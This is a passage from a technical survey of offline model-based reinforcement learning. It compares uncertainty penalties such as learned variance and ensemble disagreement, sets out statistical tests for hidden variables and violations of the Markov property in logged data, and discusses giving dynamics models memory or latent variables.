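Yu and colleagues compared their penalty, which uses learned variance, with one based on disagreement, measured as the largest distance between a member's mean and the average mean. On two ordinary benchmark logs the results were nearly the same. Learned variance averaged returns of 6,406 on a running task and 1,916 on a walking task, and disagreement averaged 6,449 and 1,924. They also built two tasks that required behaviour absent from the log. A simulated animal had to jump after a log of only running, and a four-legged body had to run at an angle of 30 degrees after a log of running straight ahead. Learned variance did better on both, averaging 4,017 against 3,577 on the jumping task and 2,531 against 2,256 on the angled run. Without any penalty, the same algorithm averaged −981 and 19 on these two tasks.

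On the jumping task they also tried penalising the model's true prediction error, which they could get from the simulator. This scored 3,819, slightly less than penalising learned variance. They concluded that their penalty estimates model error well. That seems fair for these tasks, but the reason it worked may not apply to others. The simulated bodies move deterministically, so a model with the full state has no real noise to learn. The sine-curve experiment of Jiménez and colleagues showed that a network's own errors can inflate its learned variance, and in a deterministic simulator nothing else can. A penalty on learned variance then works as a penalty on model error. In a log with a hidden variable or real noise, these would also add to the learned variance and so increase the penalty.

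Lu, Ball and colleagues compared six penalties on simulated running and hopping tasks in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their transfer test, they trained an ensemble on one log and measured how well each penalty tracked the squared prediction error on logs from other policies. They also designed a harder test to imitate model exploitation. They trained policies inside the model with no penalty, kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and recorded the states and actions from their rollouts in the model. Then they ran each state-action pair in the real simulator and compared the result with the model's prediction.

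The table gives their rank correlations between penalty and error. A value of 1 means the penalty ranks the steps in exactly the same order as the error does, and 0 means the two rankings are uncorrelated.

| Penalty | Running, transfer | Hopping, transfer | Running, exploitation | Hopping, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest learned standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
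| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The two weakest penalties compare whole distributions. The variance of log-likelihoods measures how much the members differ in the likelihood they assign to the same sampled next state, and the leave-one-out divergence measures how far one member's Gaussian is from the combined Gaussian of the others. Lu and colleagues think both are too sensitive to the quality of each member's estimated distribution. The other four differ little from each other, and all of them did worse on the running task when policies were exploiting the model.

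They also tested how well the penalties detect large prediction errors and unfamiliar steps. The best four scored between 0.89 and 0.90 at separating the 10% of steps with the worst prediction errors from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The scores were only 0.76 to 0.79 for finding the 10% of steps farthest from anything in the log. In one rollout, the model made a large error on transitions that closely resembled its training data. Penalties of this kind therefore track prediction error more closely than unfamiliarity, at least where the missing information isn't in a hidden variable.

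Lu and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the penalty, $\lambda$, the number of members and the rollout length for each of 12 benchmark logs. The search chose the ensemble standard deviation for six logs, the ensemble variance for three and the largest learned standard deviation for three. All three penalties include the learned variance. The search never chose the pairwise difference. The average score was 65.2, compared with 34.2 when they ran *MOPO* with its original settings. The chosen values of $\lambda$ ranged from 0.21 to 39, so 28 falls within that range, but the values aren't comparable between tasks because rewards and states have different scales.

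None of this work tested a penalty against a hidden variable. Lu and colleagues say that their environments, like all those considered in earlier offline model-based work, are deterministic. Their logs lacked one quantity, a displacement value that the simulator needs to start from a given state. They set it to zero and found that this didn't affect the dynamics, so it isn't a hidden variable in the sense used here. Yu and colleagues also tried a simulator of HIV treatment, which is closer to the medical cases where hidden variables are a worry. But their agent observed the amount of virus, the strength of the immune response and the numbers of infected and uninfected cells, and they don't mention withholding any variable.

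With neither a persistent hidden variable nor real randomness, these benchmarks could not have revealed either failure at the gates.

### What people penalise now

Researchers still use all these measures in 2026, but they often describe the same penalty differently. Yu and colleagues meant the largest learned standard deviation to cover both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, while Lu and colleagues call it "Max Aleatoric". *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* uses the same formula and recommends it as an effective way to represent epistemic uncertainty.

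Other works attribute a different formula to *MOPO*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says methods of this type usually measure epistemic uncertainty, as opposed to irreducible randomness, by ensemble disagreement. *UNIQ* (2026) also describes the penalty as model disagreement. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* says it follows Yu and colleagues, but its penalty uses the range of the members' predictions. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* cites papers from 2020 to 2025, including *MOPO*, as penalising the standard deviation of ensemble predictions, which could mean either the spread that each member predicts or the spread between members.

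At the gates, the $\lambda$ that changes the planner's choice differs by a factor of 100 between the two readings. Someone who reads that a policy's training penalised epistemic uncertainty therefore can't tell whether the policy will keep pushing at a locked gate or avoid harmless noise. The formula in the paper may not settle this either. Lu and colleagues found several differences between published descriptions and code, including that the HALT state of *MOReL* doesn't appear in its authors' code. A reviewer should look at the code that computes $u$, and preferably record the learned variance and the disagreement separately. High learned variance with low disagreement is a reason to check for a missing variable, though it doesn't prove that there is one, and the combined number doesn't show this pattern.

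*Biased Dreams* (2026) states explicitly that agreement between members indicates a reliable model of the environment if the model has sufficient capacity. The fixed gate shows that the inputs must also be sufficient, since even a tiny network has the capacity to represent a probability of 0.5. *CAPSULE* (2026) combines learned variance and disagreement into a total uncertainty for safe exploration, but its learned variance depends only on the state, because estimates that also depended on the action were poor when data were limited. Such a model would assign the same learned variance to pushing the gate as to walking away from it.

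Other methods don't use an explicit penalty. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) trains the policy against the worst dynamics in a set of plausible models, and uses the standard deviation across the ensemble only to monitor the result. In its experiments, sharp rises in this standard deviation coincided with drops in the estimated value, and the policy gradually learned to avoid the regions where they occurred. The hybrid-belief method also plans pessimistically by giving more weight to the models that predict the lowest values.

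Neither approach helps at the fixed gate if the plausible models come from the ensemble. Of five members trained on 10,000 pushes, the most pessimistic typically predicts a success rate of about 0.494. Planning with that member alone reduces the predicted value of the gate from 0.872 to 0.869. The hybrid-belief method's theoretical bound on how far its estimate can exceed the real return assumes that the ensemble very probably contains the true dynamics. According to the paper, this is easy to achieve with good data coverage and a large pool of models. But the fixed gate either always opens or never opens, and training on single pushes won't produce a member that predicts either, however large the pool.

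Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, go further and drop pessimism about the model altogether, arguing that it prevents policies from generalising beyond the log. They draw the model for each simulated transition from the ensemble, favouring members whose predictions fit the current value estimates, and limit how far the policy can change in each update. However they weighted the members at the gate, the mixture would still predict about 0.5. They and the hybrid-belief paper test their methods on both stochastic and deterministic benchmarks. A noisy benchmark can show whether a method avoids harmless randomness, as a variance penalty does at the random gate. Exposing the error at the fixed gate would also require an unrecorded variable that persists from one step to the next.

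## Testing logged data for a missing variable

If a hidden variable persists through an episode, a model that omits it makes similar errors throughout that episode. The checks below test for this pattern in logs with several transitions per episode, starting with the check that takes the least work. Most of them require each transition's episode and its position in that episode, so logs should keep both.

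### Patterns in the model's errors

The first step is to train an ordinary Markov model and compute its residuals on held-out episodes. A residual is the recorded next state minus the predicted mean. If the observed state has the Markov property and the model fits well, residuals from different steps of an episode are uncorrelated.

Suppose each logged episode now contains two pushes, and the model predicts 0.5 for both. At the fixed gate, the two residuals are both $+0.5$ or both $-0.5$, so their product is always 0.25. At the random gate, the product is equally likely to be $+0.25$ or $-0.25$, so it averages zero. Ten episodes are nearly enough to tell the gates apart, because at the random gate there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the two pushes have the same outcome in every episode.

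Calculating the correlation for several gaps in time shows how long the hidden variable lasts, and so how long a plan has to be before treating the variable as fresh noise does serious damage. With a constant current, the raft's residuals have a correlation of 0.99 however far apart they are. If the current reversed with probability 0.1 each minute, the correlation would be 0.79 for residuals one minute apart and 0.11 for residuals ten minutes apart.

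A related check is to train another model that also receives earlier observations and actions, and compare the two models' losses on held-out episodes. Knowing the result of the first push reduces the loss on the second from 0.69 nats to zero at the fixed gate, but leaves it at 0.69 at the random gate. Earlier actions are useful inputs because the behaviour policy may have reacted to the hidden variable. For example, a doctor who has already raised a dose twice may know something about the patient that the record omits.

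Each episode should go entirely into the training set or the held-out set. If transitions from one patient are in both, a flexible model can recognise the patient from an exact height and weight and learn that patient's average response. The residuals will then look clean, even though the model would do badly on a new patient.

Correlated residuals do not always mean that a variable is missing. A model that fits badly, like the regularised ensemble on the sine curve, makes similar errors in neighbouring states, and consecutive states are usually neighbours. A more flexible model should remove this kind of correlation. Noisy sensors are another possible cause. If a thermometer's readings are erratic, the last five together give a better estimate of the temperature than the latest one alone, so adding past readings to the model's input can improve its predictions even though the log records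 every relevant quantity.

The correlation can also miss a hidden variable that changes the spread of the outcomes but not their mean, so it is sensible to check the squared residuals for correlation as well. If the water were rough in some episodes and calm in others, with no current, the raft's residuals would be uncorrelated but their squares would be correlated.

### A formal test of the Markov property

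These checks don't say how large a correlation has to be before it counts as evidence. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, developed a statistical test that does. Write $x_t$ for the observed state and action at time $t$. If the Markov property holds, then for any functions $g$ and $h$ and any gap $q \ge 2$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(o_{t+q}) - \mathbb{E}[g(o_{t+q})\mid x_{t+q-1}]\big)\big(h(x_t) - \mathbb{E}[h(x_t)\mid x_{t+1}]\big)\Big] = 0 .$$

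The first bracket is the error in predicting a state from the step before it. The second is the error in predicting an earlier state and action from the step after them. Under the Markov property the two errors are unrelated, so their product averages zero. The average is usually nonzero when a hidden variable affects both errors.

The test needs a forward model for the first bracket and a backward model for the second. The average is zero if either model is right, so small errors in both have little effect. Shi and colleagues use random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and compute each product on episodes held out from training. For $g$ and $h$ they take 100 random pairs of sine and cosine waves. Averages of such waves can describe any distribution, so the test can also detect a change in spread. The test rejects the Markov property if the largest average over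 all waves and gaps exceeds a threshold found by simulation.

After a rejection, the user adds the previous step to the state and tests again. If the test stops rejecting once the state covers four steps, four steps of history are probably enough. If it still rejects at the longest history the user tries, the process is probably partially observable.

They applied this test to eight weeks of hourly records from six people with type 1 diabetes. The state contained blood glucose, carbohydrates eaten and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. The p-values for one to four hours of history were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so they chose four hours. A policy trained with four hours of history had an estimated value of −52.6, compared with −90.8 for one hour. A value of zero would mean that glucose always stayed in the normal range. This difference suggests that a Markov model of the same log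 would have mistaken some effects of earlier meals and doses for noise. But the values are estimates from six patients, and eight hours of history scored −54.9, close to the result for four.

Their simulated example is closer to the fixed gate. A tiger stays behind one of two doors for a whole game, and the agent listens 20 times, hearing it on the correct side 70% of the time. At a significance level of 10%, the test rejected the Markov property in well over half of the simulated logs in almost every setting. Shi (2025) reports in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* that the rejection rate was close to 1 with at least 100 episodes and up to seven steps of history. When the researchers added the tiger's true position to the state, the rejection rate was about the 10% expected when the Markov property holds.

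Shi also reports that the 2020 test sometimes rejects too often when the Markov property holds, and considers a 2023 version with neural networks more reliable. Neither version can detect every violation, because some kinds of dependence make the average zero for all choices of $g$ and $h$. The theory also assumes that the logged actions depended only on the current observed state, which is doubtful if doctors looked at earlier readings.

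The test's result can depend on how the state is defined. Suppose the state tested at the fixed gate includes the result of the last push. That result perfectly predicts the next one, and earlier data add nothing, so the Markov property holds after the first push. A test on those later pushes would correctly find no violation, but this finding would not apply to an ensemble whose only input is a shut gate. It is easy to include the push's result by mistake, because Shi and colleagues recommend adding the reward to the next state, and at the gate the reward reveals whether the push worked. The test should therefore use the same inputs as the dynamics model, or the user should check directly whether the extra quantities improve the model's predictions.

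### Scores that measure the size of a violation

With enough data, a formal test will reject the Markov property even if the violation is too small to matter. Two scores are meant to measure how serious a violation is.

*Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2025) scores Markov violations using PCMCI, a causal-discovery method. PCMCI computes partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities vary together once the linear effects of others are removed. In a Markov process, no partial correlation should remain between quantities two or more steps apart. The score adds up the significant correlations between quantities two to five steps apart, giving more weight to longer gaps and smaller p-values. Because p-values shrink as data accumulate, the same violation scores higher in a longer log, so scores from logs of different lengths are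 hard to compare.

The experiments used three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a two-link arm. With all variables present, the score was close to zero. When Mysore removed the pole's angle or angular velocity, or the pendulum's angular velocity, the score rose and the agents' performance fell. Removing the cart's position made little difference. The score did not detect strong noise added independently to each observation, staying near zero even though the noise ruined performance on the pole task. The method's partial correlations also detect only linear relationships.

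The newer Markov Violation Score, from Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, allows for nonlinear dynamics. A random forest predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Two linear regressions then try to predict the forest's errors, one from the same inputs and the other from those inputs plus the two previous steps. The score is the fraction by which history reduces the squared error on the last 30% of the data:

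$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{current}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{history}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{current}}},$$

with negative values set to zero.

Mysore tested the score on 16 combinations of a task and a learning algorithm, adding a sensor error that drifted over time. Such an error is a persistent hidden variable, so the score should rise as more of the error carries over from one step to the next. It rose in only 7 of the 16 cases, fell in 8, and showed no clear trend in one. The best result was on a simulated running animal, with a rank correlation of 0.78 between carry-over and score.

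Mysore attributes the falling scores to the forest, which was flexible enough to learn the pattern of the sensor error, mostly in tasks with few variables, and so left nothing for the regressions to detect. A low score can therefore mean either that the observations are Markov or that the forest has already learned the pattern that would show they are not. One suggested fix is to drop the forest and compare models with and without history directly, as in the check above, but this produces more false alarms. The score has no known error rates, and nobody had tried it with model-based or offline reinforcement learning when the paper appeared.

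Comparing held-out losses is probably the best first step for a dynamics log, followed by a formal test if the result is unclear. The scores are more useful for comparing versions of the same log than for declaring a log safe.

### Comparing rollouts with real episodes

The next check is whether the model's rollouts spread out as much as real trajectories. For each held-out episode, you can start the model in the first state, simulate many rollouts, and see where the real trajectory falls among them at each step.

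The table shows the standard deviation of the raft's position in metres, for the model and for two kinds of current.

| Minutes | Model's rollouts | Constant current | Current that reverses with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 29.3 |

The model is correct at one minute whether the current is constant or sometimes reverses. After that, the ratio of real to predicted spread keeps growing if the current is constant, but levels off at about three if it sometimes reverses.

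Another way to present the result is to count how often the real position falls inside the model's 90% interval. With a constant current, the interval contains nearly every real position after one or two minutes, so the model seems slightly too cautious. The interval contains only 21% of real positions after three minutes and almost none after four.

If the logged actions depended on earlier results, the simulation should include the behaviour policy instead of replaying recorded actions. Suppose people push a gate until it opens, up to five times. In every episode with five recorded pushes, the first four failed. Replaying five pushes in the model would compare all its rollouts with episodes selected for failure, so even the random gate would seem to have a hidden lock.

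*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends this kind of validation and advises tracking interval coverage, ensemble disagreement and predicted safety cost as rollouts get longer. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) shows that the choice of horizon can change which of two models is more accurate. A model trained on its own rollouts was more accurate over 368 steps, on all ten held-out episodes, than one trained to predict a single step from logged states, but it was less accurate over one step. The audit also covers a published model with no record of its training data, so it does not describe any test of that model as held-out.

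Rollouts can be too narrow for reasons other than a hidden variable. *HopCast* (2025) found that its own method gave better-calibrated multi-step predictions than probabilistic ensembles did with any of three ways of carrying uncertainty from step to step. Overly narrow rollouts are stronger evidence of a hidden variable if the residuals are also correlated within episodes.

Rescaling the spread can correct its size, but it doesn't give the model the missing variable. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) fits a separate scaling factor for each rollout length on part of the held-out data and tests it on the rest. For the raft, a factor of five at 25 minutes would give the correct standard deviation, but the model still wouldn't predict that a raft which has drifted east for ten minutes will continue east.

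The same comparison is possible with rewards. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, estimate the value of each observed state and action in two ways. One estimate adds the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next observed state, which assumes the Markov property. The other averages the total rewards that actually followed, which does not. They prove that the difference is always zero if the Markov property holds, and almost always non-zero for a broad class of partially observable processes. (The lambda in the name refers to a setting of the value estimator, not to the weight of an uncertainty penalty.)

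In the gate example, suppose everyone in the log pushes once and, after each failure, is equally likely to push again or walk away. As before, opening the gate earns 1 and each push costs 0.05. At the random gate, the one-step estimate of the value of a push and the average return after a push are both 0.60. At the fixed gate, two thirds of the logged pushes are at locked gates, and the one-step estimate is 0.425 but the average return is only 0.25.

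This check usefully concentrates on hidden variables that affect the reward, but it can miss even some of those. Allen and colleagues built a problem in which the agent sees two colours in turn and then has to choose a direction that depends on both. Every observation has an average return of zero under every memoryless policy, so the two estimates agree even though the agent needs memory. Adding a randomly chosen one-bit memory was nearly always enough to make them differ. The theory applies to fully trained value estimates, so in practice a difference may just mean that one of them hasn't converged.

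### Deleting a variable that matters

The checks so far examine the log. A deletion test shows whether the uncertainty penalty would respond if the log were incomplete. It involves removing a recorded variable known to matter, retraining the ensemble and the policy, and comparing the penalties before and after. The variable should persist over several steps, like the one that might be missing. Deleting the cart's position in the pole task would be a poor test because the agent hardly needs it.

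Checking whether the penalty rises is not enough. Suppose a log of 10,000 one-minute raft journeys records the current. The learned standard deviation is 0.1 metres, and the members' means differ by about 0.0014 metres. After someone deletes the current from the log, the standard deviation is about 1.0 metres and the means differ by about 0.01 metres. The sevenfold rise in disagreement looks like a success, but the disagreement is still only one centimetre, while the model's predicted mean is wrong by a metre in every episode.

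A better criterion is whether the penalty changes the policy enough to keep it from exploiting the missing variable. The model trained on the complete log can stand in for the real environment. One can train a policy with the penalty on the reduced log, run it in the complete model, and compare its return there with the return the reduced model predicted. If the predicted return is much higher, the penalty has failed for a variable whose effect is known, and there is little reason to trust it for an unknown one. The complete model has its own errors, so this works best for situations the log covers well.

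Mysore ran a deletion experiment on the pole task, using the Markov Violation Score rather than a penalty. Hiding both velocities raised the score from 0 to 0.42 on data from a trained policy. Without the velocities, an ordinary policy earned 43 points out of 500, while one that also received the two previous observations earned all 500.

On data from a random policy, however, the score was only 0.002. The velocities affect the next position under any policy, so this was a missed detection. Mysore suggests that a trained policy stays in a narrow range of states where the missing velocities matter more. A deletion test that works on one policy's log may fail on another's, so it should use data from the actual behaviour policy.

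### Predicting outcomes in pairs

Correlated residuals show that something is missing on average over the log. A planner would benefit more from an estimate for each state and action. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, obtain one by training a model on pairs of outcomes from the same situation. The model predicts one outcome, then predicts the other after seeing the first. If the model's probabilities were already correct, seeing the first outcome would not improve its prediction of the second. They call any use of the first outcome cheating, and measure how much of it occurs.

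Let $\hat p_1(y \mid x)$ be the predicted probability of outcome $y$ given the inputs $x$, and $\hat p_2(y \mid y, x)$ the probability of getting $y$ again after seeing it once. The measure is

$$V(y \mid x) = \hat p_1(y \mid x)\,\big(\hat p_2(y \mid y,x) - \hat p_1(y \mid x)\big).$$

At the fixed gate, the first push opens the gate with probability 0.5, and a gate that has opened once always opens again, so $V = 0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.25$. At the random gate, the result of the first push does not change the probability that the second push opens the gate, so $V = 0.5 \times (0.5 - 0.5) = 0$. When each push has only two possible outcomes, $V$ is the covariance between the results of the two pushes, which the residual check measured.

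The test also works for intermediate cases. If half the gates opened with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, a second success after a first would have a probability of 0.82, and $V$ would be 0.16. The total variance of 0.25 would then consist of 0.16 from differences between gates and 0.09 from randomness at each gate, a split that cannot be calculated from single transitions.

Johnson and colleagues prove that, if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, $V$ equals the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true one. This gives a confidence interval for the true probability. For example, in at least 95% of the situations where the model predicts 0.5 with $V = 0.0001$, the true probability is between about 0.455 and 0.545. The proof does not assume that the model is flexible enough to represent the truth.

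They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what fraction of people would choose each label. Since the researchers knew these fractions, they could compare each method's estimate of its own squared error with the actual error. "Scrambled" is a harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels in the middle of each picture.

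| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated error, scrambled | Actual error, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, best network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, but the disagreement among its members did not change. All methods trained on two labels per picture. The ensemble received them as separate examples, much as a dynamics model receives shuffled transitions, so it could not learn that two people looking at the same picture tend to agree.

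These errors occurred partly because the networks failed to use information in the picture. The method does not distinguish a missing input from a poorly used one, so a large $V$ in a dynamics model does not prove that there is a hidden variable.

Another experiment used a grid world called Frozen Lake, where an agent can reach its goal faster by crossing a lake, but a random patch of the lake is unsafe in each episode. The expert demonstrators always knew where the patch was and avoided it, but the model saw it only half the time. A model trained by ordinary imitation would learn to cross the lake at random whenever the patch was hidden, and would sometimes cross the unsafe part.

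The researchers trained the model on pairs of demonstrations that shared the same unsafe patch. Before using a path, they computed its confidence, $\hat p_1/\hat p_2$. Suppose the model gives a path a probability of $\hat p_1 = 0.1$, which rises to $\hat p_2 = 0.2$ when the model is conditioned on another expert taking that path. The confidence is then 0.5, and there could be up to a 50% chance that no expert would take the path in the current episode. They accepted only paths whose confidence was within 0.05 of 1. The agent still took shortcuts across the lake when the patch was visible, but went around when the patch was hidden.

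Johnson and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and it concerns imitation rather than planning with a dynamics model. But $\sqrt V$ would be a promising penalty. It is 0.5 at the fixed gate and 0 at the random gate, so any $\lambda$ above 0.28 would make the planner choose the safe route over five pushes at the fixed gate without penalizing pushes at the random one. The planner still wouldn't push once and leave after a failure, because that requires a model that uses history.

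The method requires pairs of logged outcomes that share the hidden value but are otherwise independent. Two pushes at the same gate qualify unless the first one damages the latch. If the variable changes during an episode, $V$ measures only the part that lasts from one outcome to the next. In continuous problems, the same state and action rarely occur twice, so the model has to learn from pairs of similar situations. Good calibration is also harder when outcomes are complicated. In a language experiment, the confidence should never have exceeded 1 but occasionally reached 10,000 or more.

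### When the tests find nothing

The original log has one push per episode, so it contains no pairs and no test can separate the gates. Pairing pushes from different episodes doesn't help, because each episode has its own lock setting and the covariance would be zero at both gates. Pairing across episodes can work if they share a hidden value. For example, if a log identifies patients across hospital visits, two visits by one patient can form a pair. Otherwise, somebody has to collect repeated pushes within an episode.

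Even with long episodes, every check can miss a hidden variable that changes independently at each step. Suppose the gate's lock resets at random before every push and is unlocked half of the time. An operator who can see the lock pushes with probability 0.9 when it is unlocked and 0.1 when it is locked. The logged pushes succeed 90% of the time, but a policy that always pushes succeeds only 50%. Successive results are independent, so the residuals are uncorrelated, the Markov test finds no violation and $V$ is zero.

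Bruns-Smith proves that a hidden variable of this kind usually biases the estimated transitions if it influenced the logged actions. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) adds that the Markov property can be tested from the observed states and actions, but correcting the bias requires further assumptions. For this reason, *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022) suggests using the test of Shi and colleagues to check that hidden influences have no memory, rather than to check that none exist. Only knowledge of how people chose the logged actions can rule out this bias.

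A hidden variable can also stay constant throughout the log. If every raft journey took place in a month when the current ran east, the model would predict eastward drift accurately and its residuals would look normal. The missing variable would cause prediction errors only when the current changed direction.

Finally, a large effect can go undetected in a small log. With 100 pairs of pushes, the estimated covariance at the random gate has a standard error of 0.025, so an estimate near zero is compatible with a true value of about 0.05. With a covariance that large, half of the gates could open 72% of the time and the other half 28%. Five pushes would then all fail about 10% of the time, compared with the 3% that the model predicts. With 10,000 pairs, an estimate near zero would be compatible with a covariance of only about 0.005, and the chance of five failures would be at most about 4%.

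## Giving the model memory or a latent variable

A model that observes only that the gate is shut has to give every push the same chance of success. If it also receives the results of earlier pushes, it can predict that a gate that stayed shut on the last push will probably stay shut on the next. It can learn this only from a log that contains repeated pushes. If the log has none, a push after a failure is at least an unfamiliar input, and the members of an ensemble may disagree about the outcome.

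### A failed push as a new input

Take the log of 10,000 single pushes at the fixed gate, and give the model one more input, the number $f$ of failed pushes so far in the episode. In this log, $f$ is always 0. A very simple network might predict that the gate opens with probability

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+wf)}} .$$

Training brings every member's $b$ close to 0, which gives a probability of about 0.5 for a first push. It leaves each member's $w$ at its starting value, because $w$ has no effect on the prediction when $f$ is 0. Members that agree about the first push therefore differ about the second. If the starting values of $w$ have a standard deviation of 1, the predictions for a second push have a standard deviation of about 0.21, compared with 0.005 for a first push.

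With this input, a disagreement penalty can produce the sensible plan of pushing once and leaving after a failure. Suppose again that an open gate is worth 1, each push subtracts 0.05, and a safe route worth 0.6 stays available. After a failure, the ensemble's average prediction is still about 0.5, so one more push seems to be worth 0.15 more than leaving. A $\lambda$ of 0.75 cancels this advantage but lowers the value of the first push by only about 0.004. The planner then earns 0.75 at the fixed gate, up from 0.65. It also earns 0.75 at the random gate, where pushing all five times would earn 0.89, but that loss is reasonable when the log contains no second pushes.

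However, the members are not guaranteed to disagree. As in Young's linear example, the amount of disagreement comes from the starting weights. If these had a standard deviation of 0.1, the spread for a second push would be only 0.025, and the planner would need a $\lambda$ of 6. Weight decay, a common regulariser that pulls all weights towards zero, would eventually bring $w$ to zero in every member, so they would all predict 0.5 again. Code that drops constant inputs before training would have the same effect.

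A small experiment by Ni and colleagues is more encouraging. They trained an ensemble on a log from a two-armed slot machine in which nobody had pulled the second arm. The members' disagreement was about ten times larger for the second arm than for the first. But an action that never occurs is an unusually obvious gap in the data. A large network that receives dozens of past observations may well give almost the same output for an unfamiliar history as for a familiar one.

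### Updating a belief about the gate

When the log contains several pushes per episode, the history improves the prediction itself. Maximum-likelihood training still produces an average over the hidden variable's possible values, but each value is weighted by the probability that Bayes' rule gives it based on the episode so far.

Suppose that a good gate opens with probability 0.8 at each push and a bad gate with probability 0.2, and that the two kinds are equally common. After $n$ failures in a row,

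$$P(\text{good} \mid n \text{ failures}) = \frac{0.2^n}{0.2^n+0.8^n},$$

and the chance that the next push succeeds is 0.2 plus 0.6 times this probability.

| Failures so far | Chance that the gate is good | Chance that the next push succeeds | Markov model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

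The Markov model in the last column has learned only from first pushes. The true chances equal the hourly recovery rates of the frail and robust patients because the calculation is the same.

A model that uses history also produces consistent rollouts, since each simulated result becomes part of the history for the next step. It gives five failures in a row a probability of

$$0.5 \times 0.68 \times 0.765 \times 0.791 \times 0.798 = 0.164,$$

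which equals $\tfrac12(0.2^5+0.8^5)$, the result of averaging over the hidden variable once per episode. The Markov model gives 0.031.

If the penalty for a push is raised to 0.12 and the safe route stays available, another push is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 0.30. An agent that updates its belief switches to the safe route after two failures, and its predicted and actual average returns are both 0.68. A planner with the Markov model pushes up to five times, with a predicted average return of 0.76 and an actual one of 0.66.

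Tracking the history need not take much memory. Each success multiplies the odds that the gate is good by 4, and each failure divides them by 4, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Ten pushes have 1,024 possible sequences of results but only 11 possible beliefs. A model that learns a good summary therefore needs much less data than one that treats each history separately. The calculation assumes that the logged pushes did not depend on the kind of gate, since adding history doesn't remove confounding.

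### Four ways to carry information forward

Designers have several ways to give a dynamics model this kind of memory.

| Design | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Window of recent observations | Recent steps contain the evidence about the hidden variable | A larger input that needs more data, and the loss of older evidence |
| Recurrent network | Training finds a useful summary of the whole past | Training on whole sequences, and a summary that is hard to interpret |
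| Latent variable fixed per episode | The hidden variable stays constant, and the log shows which transitions share it | Inference in every new episode |
| Latent state updated at each step | One vector can hold everything relevant, including variables that change | Possible drift during rollouts, and errors that are hard to see |

A window of recent observations is the easiest form of memory to add. *BWM* (2026), which predicts what a robot's camera will see, gives its model the initial image, a fixed number of recent images and the planned movements. As a rollout continues, generated images replace the recorded ones in the window. Evidence about a hidden variable then lasts only if the model reproduces it in its predictions. For example, if a patient had an allergic reaction twenty visits ago and the window covers ten, the model will treat the allergy as unknown and in effect draw it again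 at random, unless something in those ten visits reflects the reaction.

*FutureWorlds* (2026) measured how much a video model of this kind relies on its recent history. The model's squared error after 32 frames was 41%, 58% and 29% lower on three robot datasets when it received the initial state and the six latest states than when it received only the latest state. This probably overstates the benefit of a window, because the researchers removed the history from a network that had trained with it. A network trained on single states from the start might have done better.

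A recurrent network instead keeps a vector of numbers as its memory and updates it after each observation and action. At the gate, this vector would only need to hold the difference between successes and failures. In *Learning and Understanding a Disentangled Feature Representation for Hidden Parameters*, Reale and Russell (2022) tested whether such a memory contains the hidden variable. Their environments included a car on a hill with one of three strengths of gravity, a robot arm with one of three joint strengths, and a drone with an unknown payload. They trained a recurrent model on 5,000 episodes of each problem. They then tried to estimate the hidden value from the model's memory, using 30 labelled episodes as examples and testing on 100 others. The estimates improved as each episode went on.

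An ordinary recurrent memory mixes lasting facts with temporary ones, such as the latest movement. To separate them, Reale and Russell also trained the model to make predictions with memory vectors from other moments in the same episode. Only information that holds throughout the episode helps with these predictions. The resulting memory gave earlier and more accurate estimates than the ordinary one in every environment. The method assumes a single hidden variable that never changes within an episode. Reale and Russell suggest reserving a separate part of the memory for variables that do change.

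Hidden-parameter models build this assumption in from the start. Perez and colleagues give each task a latent vector $z$, which all of its transitions share. They fit the dynamics networks together with a distribution $q(z)$ for each task. Leaving out the reward, this means maximising

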